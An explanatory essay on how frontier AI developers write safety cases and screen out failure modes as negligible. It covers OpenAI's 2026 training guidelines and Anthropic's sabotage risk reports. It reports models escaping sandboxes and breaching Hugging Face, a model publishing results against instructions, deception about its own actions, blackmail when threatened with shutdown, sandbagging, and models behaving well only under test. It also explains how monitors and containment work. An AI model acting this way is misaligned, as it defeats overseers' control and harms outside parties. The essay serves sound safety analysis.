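# How AI developers document catastrophic failure modes they judge too unlikely to act on

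## What a safety case is and how a failure mode comes to be called negligible

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some regulators will not license a nuclear plant, a railway or an offshore oil platform without one. Since about 2024, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have been adopting safety cases to help decide whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. Nobody can guard against every conceivable accident, so anyone writing a safety case has to set aside some possible failures as too unlikely to act on. With frontier AI, a few of those failures could kill thousands of people or more. Outsiders can judge whether the developer was right to set them aside only if somebody wrote down the reasons.

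### The parts of a safety case, and where it came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a chance below one in ten million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is the chain of claims linking the evidence to the objective. The evidence can be test results, expert surveys, or records of how the company works. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds: who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. In the paper's example, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and software tools, plus some further training, and has to write a new safety case once the model improves by more than that.

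A safety case needs more than good test results, because the developer must explain why those results show that the risk is acceptable. The developer also bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it isn't.

The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally shown that something was safe by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that these rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own plant as a whole, and safety cases spread as the alternative. They were later adopted in defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute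 (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, applied the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case to AI. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for more capable models. OpenAI took them up later. In September 2026 its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star", and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

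An aircraft maker builds its safety case alongside the design, and Feakins and colleagues point out that planes are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. Most of the AI work they surveyed instead justifies releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing bad enough to prevent release. By the time anyone asks about unlikely failures, the easiest chance to design them out has probably passed, and the developer can only add safeguards or accept the risk.

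### One failure mode from identification to acceptance

A failure mode is a specific way a system or its safeguards could go wrong. For example, a user might ask a model for help with a biological weapon, in wording that the model's refusal training did not cover, and get a usable answer.

Before a developer can judge a failure mode negligible, someone has to identify it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps modelled on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, an engineering method for examining how each part of a system could fail. The developer first describes everything it means to deploy, including the monitoring software and the human reviewers. Next, it names the outcomes it cannot accept. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that thieves cannot steal the model. It then splits the whole into subsystems, asks how each could cause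 a catastrophe alone, and finally asks how several could do so together. In the weapon example, the developer would discover in the last step that a user could spread the request over several accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming.

Identifying failure modes has no natural end point. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Leaving a failure mode off the list in effect assigns it a probability of zero, and there is no entry for anyone to question.

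The next step is to estimate likelihood and harm, which engineers combine to define risk. The evidence for the weapon example might include expert opinion, attempts by a red team (testers who play the attacker) to get past the refusals, and experiments on how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. Feakins and colleagues observe that most estimates in the AI literature are still qualitative, and AISI warned in 2024 that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are. So "very unlikely" in a safety case may rest on the judgement of a few people, and others might have judged differently.

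The developer then tries to reduce the risk. Removing the hazard altogether would be best, but Feakins and colleagues, who work through an example of this kind, think that is impossible here because the model learns the relevant knowledge from a body of text too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it refuse more often, though not reliably. It can also add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, filter outputs and restrict who gets access. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. To show how large it can be, the same paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer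 might accept what was left as residual risk, though a rate just under 1% is far higher than one in a million.

The last step is to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues describe how many industries divide risks into three regions: one the developer must stay out of, a middle one where it must take every reasonable measure, and one where it need do nothing more. A risk owner, meaning a named person or body with the authority to decide, either accepts the residual risk or requires more safeguards. Screening out a failure mode is different, because a team can do it at any stage, even before anyone has made a careful estimate. The team judges the failure mode negligible and does no further analysis and adds no further safeguards. When an owner wrongly accepts a risk, the filters and monitoring are still running, but a risk wrongly screened out may have no safeguards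 against it. Screening out also reverses the burden of proof, since the failure mode now counts as harmless until somebody shows otherwise.

Engineers track all this in a hazard log. A fuller version, called a risk log, lists the decision on each failure mode, the reasons for it, the owner and a review date.

### Four claims in one word

"Negligible" can stand for at least four different claims, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

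Calling a failure mode negligible can mean that it is impossible. AI developers come closest to this with what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument: the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even if nobody monitored it. One researcher's sketches of possible safety cases, published by Anthropic in 2024, describe this as probably the cleanest argument available for the models of the day. To make the argument, a red team lists strategies for causing the harm, turns them into test tasks, and trains the model on those tasks to see whether it can succeed. The argument holds only if the red team is about as inventive as the model's future users and later tools don't make the model much more capable. The tests show that the developer's own testers couldn't make the failure happen, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove that the failure is impossible.

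Calling a failure mode negligible can mean that it is very improbable. That claim needs a number with a unit, because one in a million per conversation is a very different risk from one in a million per year. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% over a period of deployment as a possible limit for a catastrophe with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million a year, which is ten thousand times stricter if the deployment lasts a year. Both groups offer their figures only as illustrations, but over that year a failure mode with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would be a hundred times below the first limit and a hundred times above the second.

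"Negligible" can also mean that the expected harm (the probability of the failure multiplied by the number of victims) is small. A very improbable failure can still have a large expected harm if it would hurt enough people.

Calling a risk negligible can also mean that reducing it isn't worth the cost. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the risk owner may stop when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This judgement depends on the price of safeguards, so the risk itself may be neither improbable nor small, and the judgement no longer holds when someone invents a cheaper safeguard. It also matters who makes the judgement, since the developer pays for the safeguard but the public would suffer most of the harm. Feakins and colleagues want regulators and users, as well as developers, to help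 decide how much residual risk to tolerate.

### What the arithmetic does to small numbers

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose a failure mode has a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year of killing a million people. Then

1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

Nobody would call the risk from a machine negligible if it killed ten workers every year, and the deaths would keep reminding people of it. The catastrophe, however, has about a 99.9% chance of not happening at all in a century, so experience will almost certainly seem to confirm that the risk was nothing to worry about.

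The same calculation shows why a single limit for "1,000 deaths or more" is crude. At one in ten million a year, an event that kills 1,000 people contributes 0.0001 expected deaths a year and one that kills a million contributes 0.1, yet both would be exactly at the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

The method starts to fail for human extinction. Feakins and colleagues remark that the severity would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance yields an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it's not clear that it does. To judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate, the risk owner has to compare it with the size of the improvement, and if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to reducing it. Someone has to put a finite figure on the harm or adopt a separate rule for extinction, and the record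 should state which they chose.

The next problem is accumulation. Suppose a team lists 200 independent failure modes and screens out each of them because its chance is only 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance that at least one of them happens within the year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. Over ten years at the same rates it is about 18%. Each of the 200 decisions may look reasonable to a reviewer who reads it alone. To keep the total under 0.1% a year, the team would have to hold each failure mode to about 1 in 200,000.

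Real failure modes are rarely independent. If many share a cause, such as a flaw in a monitor they all depend on, the chance of at least one failure falls below 2%. This is only partly reassuring, because when the shared cause occurs, several safeguards fail at once. Whether or not the failure modes are independent, the developer can work out the total risk only if it keeps a list of those it screened out, with their estimated probabilities.

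Where might a figure like 1 in 10,000 come from? Often the hope is to get it from testing, and here too there is a hard limit. If a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run of n trials would have had less than a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand trials without a failure put the rate below roughly 1 in 3,300, but showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a hundred times more often than one in a million, would still get through 10,000 trials without a failure more than a third of the time. If a system handles ten million tasks a day, a failure rate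 of one in a million means ten failures a day, while the rates that 10,000 trials can't rule out, up to 1 in 3,300, mean up to about 3,000.

All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Clymer and colleagues discuss inputs that are too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear once the public has the model. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Running more single-prompt tests would not fix this, so the kind of test matters as well as the number.

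If a model behaves differently under test, the 3/n bound applies only to its failure rate during tests, and the rate in real use could be anything. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the model behaves well only when it can tell from the task that it is being tested. After 10,000 clean runs, they should still think the chance is at least 1%, since such a model would have passed every run. Anthropic treated such behaviour as one of three forms of sabotage that a safety case for advanced models would have to rule out. One remedy sketched by an Anthropic researcher was to alter the model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real, unmonitored use, and then see whether its behaviour changes. The researcher judged that none of the sketches fully dealt with the problem. Two years later, OpenAI's guidelines recommended that developers track whether models recognise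 tests, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported.

None of these sums includes the chance that the argument which produced the numbers is itself mistaken.

### Checking a decision, or closing it

A developer that calls a failure mode negligible can write down which of the four senses it means, the estimated rate and whose judgement it relies on. Other people can then check the calculation, add up the rates for every failure mode on the list, or raise a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. The researcher who wrote the sketches for Anthropic asked that a safety case be a "clear and checkable argument", ideally one that ends in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument shows which conclusions to revisit when the evidence changes, for example after users discover a new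 way to get round a model's refusals. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

The same entry can also end the discussion. Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided, and critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The risk of false assurance seems especially high for screened-out failure modes. Once a team has written "negligible" beside one, nobody has a reason to test it, so nobody finds evidence that might contradict the entry, and whoever writes the next safety case can copy it across. Giving each entry an owner and a review date is an easy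 way to guard against this, provided that the owner has the time and authority to reopen the entry when the model or its users change.

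## OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for safety cases before frontier training

On 28 September 2026, days after pausing the training of its most capable models, OpenAI published guidelines on what a team should write down before such training. They apply to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. OpenAI argued that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. A model in the middle of RL may already be able to write and run code for hours, although its safety training isn't finished.

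OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes them hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor. The company was still writing a framework to codify these practices and expected the guidelines to change. It had already begun to apply them, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The guidelines do not bind other developers, and OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is still its Preparedness Framework, which it adapted to Californian and European rules in May 2026.

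The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of the model by OpenAI's employees or the public. A failure that appears only when people give the model real work falls outside this safety case and has to be addressed in another one.

### What the safety case covers

The three parts of the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The fullest press account is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

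The technical part starts with how the model learns. Staff and AI agents search the training tasks for flaws that would allow reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the work, and repair them. Developers set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block the run if it exceeds them. They keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from the people and programs that read its reasoning.

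The next element is containment, which means running the model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. OpenAI wants red teams to attack both the sandbox and the systems around it. The Indian Express quotes a recommendation to use checkpoints, versions of the model saved during training, for these attacks. The attacker is then about as capable as the model the sandbox has to hold, which helps with a problem that inability arguments have.

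The last technical layer is live monitoring. OpenAI asks for high recall, meaning the monitor should miss very little, even if it raises more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause by changing or rerunning parts of the training. Employees can ask to see the raw transcripts. OpenAI says developers should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings once the investigation ends. According to IT之家, the developer should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as writing training data for another model or grading it. Otherwise a failure in one run could spread to runs whose safety cases don't cover it.

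### The item on residual risk

The item that bears most directly on failure modes judged negligible is in the operational part, and it has received the least attention. Zvi Mowshowitz lists it as "Residual risk completeness" in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on his AI newsletter, and comments only that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". Bu, IT之家 and The Indian Express omit it.

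The name suggests that a safety case should cover all the risk that remains after safeguards. None of these four accounts settles which failure modes a team must list, whether it may mark one as negligible, what reasons it must give, or when someone must review the decision.

If the list of residual risks is part of the safety case, the senior leaders who approve the safety case also review the list before the run starts or continues. Under the guidelines, a newly discovered problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security hole, should trigger a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. Such a problem would presumably also reopen the list entries that relied on the broken safeguard. This still leaves a gap for failure modes about which no new information emerges.

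### Who can challenge an entry

Once a safety case is finished, another team member writes a dissent. According to Bu, this person looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. Mowshowitz's summary also calls the dissent a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that the project has already failed and then explain how. This is a good way to find missing failure modes because the dissenter starts from the disaster and doesn't need the safety case's list. The dissent also records a second estimate. If the safety case gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the dissent gives 1 in 300, later reviewers can see that the team never agreed on the first figure.

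The safety case then goes to three senior leaders, the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. A lone doubter therefore can't be outvoted, but all three work for the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. A leader who receives 200 entries will probably read closely only those that someone has flagged, and a team that thinks a failure mode is negligible has no reason to flag it.

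OpenAI also wants the senior leaders in charge of a run to be personally accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, with consequences in their performance reviews. The effect on the log depends on what leaders are penalized for. They might prefer a short log with low risk estimates if they lose standing whenever a logged failure occurs. They would have a motive to record more if they were penalized for incidents that the log omitted or dismissed without good reasons.

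Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors must get enough access to check that its contents are true. Auditors could check it against transcripts of what agents did, which OpenAI recommends keeping in write-once storage so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter them later. For example, if an entry rests on the claim that no agent has tried to leave its sandbox, an auditor can search the transcripts for attempts.

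### An invented log entry

The entry below is invented, including the people and all the numbers. Its fields are not OpenAI's but follow ordinary practice in corporate risk management, as described in two trade articles from SC Media. *Writing a risk acceptance record the accepting executive can sign* recommends stating what the safeguards can't do and giving at least one concrete scenario that the person signing can question. *Setting an acceptance period and the conditions that end it early* recommends tying the review date to whatever makes the decision defensible, such as how recently someone tested a safeguard.

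| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | An agent in the training run reaches the live internet. |
| Scenario | An agent stuck on a task finds a gap in its sandbox, then one in the outer network boundary, and contacts an outside service. |
| Proposed rating | 1 in 10,000 per training run; negligible. |
| Reasons | Chance that an agent seriously tries to get out: 1 in 10. Chance that it then escapes the sandbox: 1 in 50. Chance that the outer boundary also fails: 1 in 20. |
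| Assumptions | The two boundaries fail independently. The model gives up as easily as its predecessor. Nobody changes the network during the run. |
| Owner | The vice-president of research in charge of the run. |
| Dissent | One configuration error could open both boundaries (1 in 500). Newer models keep trying. Estimate: 3 in 1,000. |
| Team's reply | Adds a daily check of the configuration. Has no new evidence on persistence. |
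| Decision | Not negligible. The owner accepts the residual risk, with live monitoring and an automatic stop. |
| Review date | Eight weeks after the start, when the last test of the outer boundary expires. |
| Reopens at once if | An agent in any run reaches the internet, a red team defeats either boundary, the network changes, or agents attempt escape in more than one run in ten. |

The team's rating is a product of three estimates:

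1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/10,000.

The team has to estimate the probability of an escape from its parts because it could never measure that probability directly. By the 3/n rule, doing so would take about 30,000 training runs without an escape. The parts are easier to test. If the red team is as good at escaping as the model, about 150 failed attempts would support the figure of 1 in 50 for the sandbox, and about 60 would support 1 in 20 for the outer boundary.

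The dissenter attacks the multiplication. If the model is persistent enough to try in every run, the first factor rises from 1/10 to 1. If a single configuration error can open both boundaries, that route has to be added to the one where they fail separately:

1/50 × 1/20 + 1/500 = 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003.

The dissenter's estimate of 1 in 500 is 30 times the team's, and the dissenter has disputed only two assumptions. The daily check may lower that estimate, but the reviewers have little reason to prefer the team's figure until the team has evidence about persistence.

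They should also ask what "per run" means. One training run can contain a million separate attempts at tasks. If somebody copies the figure into another document as 1 in 10,000 per attempt, that would mean about 100 escapes in every run. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1 in 10,000, the risk per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10 billion.

The rating doesn't cover what happens after the escape. Most agents that reach the internet will do no lasting damage, so the entry also needs an estimate of the chance that an escape leads to serious harm. That chance rises with the model's hacking ability, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

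Suppose the leaders let the run go ahead, think there is a 10% chance that the dissenter is right, and oversee 50 similar runs in a year. The chance of at least one escape that year is about 0.5% at the team's rate and about 14% at the dissenter's. If an escape happens, the probability that the dissenter was right rises from 10% to about 76%, assuming that one of the two rates is correct. Without the dissent on file, the team could more easily call the escape bad luck and keep its rating.

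SC Media advises letting a risk acceptance lapse if its review date passes without a documented decision. For a training run, the sensible equivalent would be to stop the run. An entry that renews automatically would be worse than one with no review date, because it would look as though somebody had checked it.

### What OpenAI had written down before the incidents of 2026

The guidelines followed three episodes in which OpenAI's models got past limits the company had set. In its July report on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model it had told to post results only on an internal channel, although the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, and published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

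OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of failure, and the report doesn't mention any earlier estimate of how likely it was or any decision to accept it. So the public record doesn't show whether someone had considered that a more persistent model might escape and judged it unlikely, or nobody had considered it. A risk log could have shown which. The September guidelines alone would not have required one here, because they cover training and the report mainly concerns limited internal use of a model.

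Also in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes what may be the closest public equivalent to a screening decision. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and its employees' use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest kinds of work because they combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. Its monitoring did not cover all training runs and other uses of models with tools.

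Somebody had therefore ranked the work by risk and left part of it with less protection. OpenAI published the reason for the ranking only after the incident, and did not estimate the risk in the less protected part or name who had accepted it. OpenAI also doesn't say in the post whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to the monitored part. In its account of developing the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If that's right, the company already had adequate safeguards and had judged, or assumed, that research didn't need them.

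OpenAI's first response was to pause frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It then extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as a safety case should.

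OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what these agents had done.

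In August, OpenAI described new network controls designed so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet. In September, a model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Containment had failed, but monitoring worked roughly as OpenAI wanted. The monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

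OpenAI was still introducing the new controls in August, so this run may not have had them all yet. The public record doesn't show whether the run's team had logged that possibility or called it negligible. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says OpenAI later cited the pause as a costly choice it had made without knowing whether rival laboratories applied comparable standards.

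OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate matter. The company held the model back after its tests found that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI already knew how to test for these failures.

### What was in force by November

By 23 October, OpenAI was discussing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how to resume frontier training with stronger defences. Its follow-up of 18 November divides a model's development into research, use by employees, and release to others. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these decisions, which leaves the company some freedom over which ones the group sees. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the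 decisions.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also keeps teams of its strongest models trying to break out, so that it can find weaknesses before a model in training does. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In a repeat of the September incident, the automatic stop would remove the three-minute wait for a person, but not the 15 minutes before the alert, when a program could act many times a second.

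OpenAI has introduced safety cases, but as of early December 2026 no completed one for a training run appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't see which failure modes the company has listed or which ones it has screened out.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to assess whether training rewarded subversion, or scheming, whether hard tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A safety case might well depend on the claim that the first three are false and the last is true.

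Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less access than employees, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access.

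At the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what part governments would play.

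### Two criticisms

Mowshowitz doesn't explain his worry about enumeration, but presumably it is that no list of failure modes is ever complete. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a related complaint about five earlier company frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). MIRI wanted developers to estimate the chance that they would fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, and found that the frameworks almost never addressed such questions.

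A log could include an entry for "something not on the list", with a rate based on past surprises. OpenAI said the July failures were new to it, so that rate can't be tiny. If one run in 50 produced a serious failure that nobody had listed, the entry's rate would be 200 times the 1 in 10,000 in the invented example, and reviewers would be wasting their time arguing over the example.

Several of the guidelines help with unlisted failures. A dissenter can add to the list, red teams can find routes to failure that nobody imagined, and a pause stops a run whatever the cause of the trouble. The monitoring helps less than it seems to, because Bu describes its purpose as catching known types of misaligned behaviour, which are the types most likely to be on the list already.

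Mowshowitz also wants an attempt to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. In OpenAI's July report, one of the misaligned actions that the new safeguards had missed was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. OpenAI judged it to be of low severity, but the result was minor only because the command happened to time out. Attempts are also much more common than successes. In the invented entry, an agent tries to escape in one run in ten, so 20 or 30 runs would be enough to expose a badly wrong assumption about persistence, probably long before any agent escaped.

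Mowshowitz regards the guidelines as a good list of aspirations, but thinks that even if OpenAI carried out all of them, they would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In the same post he quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz is more lenient where the possible damage is limited and OpenAI can and does pay for it. Hugging Face had no say in how much risk OpenAI accepted, and neither the dissent nor the three vetoes would have given it one.

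David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including those for 12 frontier launches, until he resigned. In the essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he criticizes how the company learns and argues that AI companies need to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. In its July report, OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from its own failures, taking them as support for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a model to a limited group, watching what goes wrong, and fixing it.

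Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, now regrets helping to spread the term "iterative deployment". He accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but objects when a company releases a model with known flaws to speed up the release and little is learned from it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people will have found out. Brundage's distinction would be useful in a risk log, where an owner who accepts a known flaw could have to state what the company expects to learn by going ahead and why it can't learn the same thing in a safer setting.

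The guidelines partly address Robinson's concerns. They require a team to plan in writing before the run, to use several safeguards that would all have to fail before an agent could get out, and to have a colleague imagine the disaster in advance. But Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe in three and a half years at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that AI hasn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. If another machine-learning researcher writes the dissent, it may well share the team's blind spots.

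Robinson's other demand, which is harder to meet with documentation, is for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He wants this before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. He thinks researchers don't yet know how to do it and that more effort with current methods won't be enough. If he is right, nobody has a sound basis for a figure such as the 1 in 10 chance that an agent tries to escape, so a careful team would have to leave that factor at 1 and rely entirely on its sandbox and monitors.

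## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and the verdict "very low but not negligible"

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several arguments about whether its Claude models might contribute to a catastrophe. The first, *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic has since repeated that verdict for stronger models and, in August 2026, raised it to "low". OpenAI has not published a completed safety case for a training run.

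*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the pilot the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic avoided the term. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the pilot, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had reached a risk level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the level they saw. The pilot has three of the four parts that Buhl and colleagues look for in a safety case (an argument, evidence and a scope), but it lacks the fourth, an objective. Readers can dispute "very low", but they can't check whether the model met a limit, because Anthropic didn't set one.

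The pilot also gave Anthropic practice in writing such a report. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy on severe risks, would require one only for models above a certain threshold in automating AI research. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below that threshold, so no decision under the policy depended on the verdict.

### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned autonomous actions will contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. The definition excludes deliberate misuse of a model by people who want to do harm, as well as everyday faults such as flattering users or cheating on coding tests.

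In another respect the definition is broad, because the model doesn't have to hurt anyone itself. It would count if the model quietly spoiled research on making its successors safe and one of those successors caused a disaster years later. The sabotage could therefore be over long before anybody saw any harm.

### Three claims about Opus 4

Anthropic first argues that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of work on its own. Much of the evidence is a record of its mistakes, such as occasionally getting two-digit sums wrong and trying to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model that makes such mistakes would probably fail to carry out a long conspiracy.

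The next claim is that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to. Anthropic tested this in three ways:

- In SHADE-Arena, the model gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and has to finish the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it was unable to stop itself from mentioning the side task.
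- In a second test, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It either sabotaged the work obviously enough for a weaker model to catch it, or did the work adequately.
- In a third, it had to misbehave rarely enough to slip past spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use.

Anthropic admits that it isn't highly confident it got the best possible performance out of Opus 4. With better prompting, the model might have been better at sabotage.

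Finally, Anthropic claims that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The claim relies mainly on a pre-release audit that included well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of people interacting with the model. In contrived scenarios during the audit, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, though it nearly always did so openly. The auditors found no goal that carried over into ordinary use. Anthropic allows that the model may still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated situations.

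These claims depend on one another. The audit is good evidence about the model's goals only if the model can't recognise the tests and behave well until they are over. Anthropic thinks it can't, mainly because the model is bad at hiding things. If Anthropic were wrong about that, the audit would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that substantially weakening any one pillar of its argument could substantially raise the risk.

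### Nine pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic then assesses nine pathways, each an intermediate event that could lead to a catastrophe. For each pathway, it judges how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single action would be, and it rates each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. The table gives the ratings for the two reasons that appear in every pathway.

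| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Lack of motive | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor work) across safety research | Frequent, easy | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, difficult | Moderate | Moderate |
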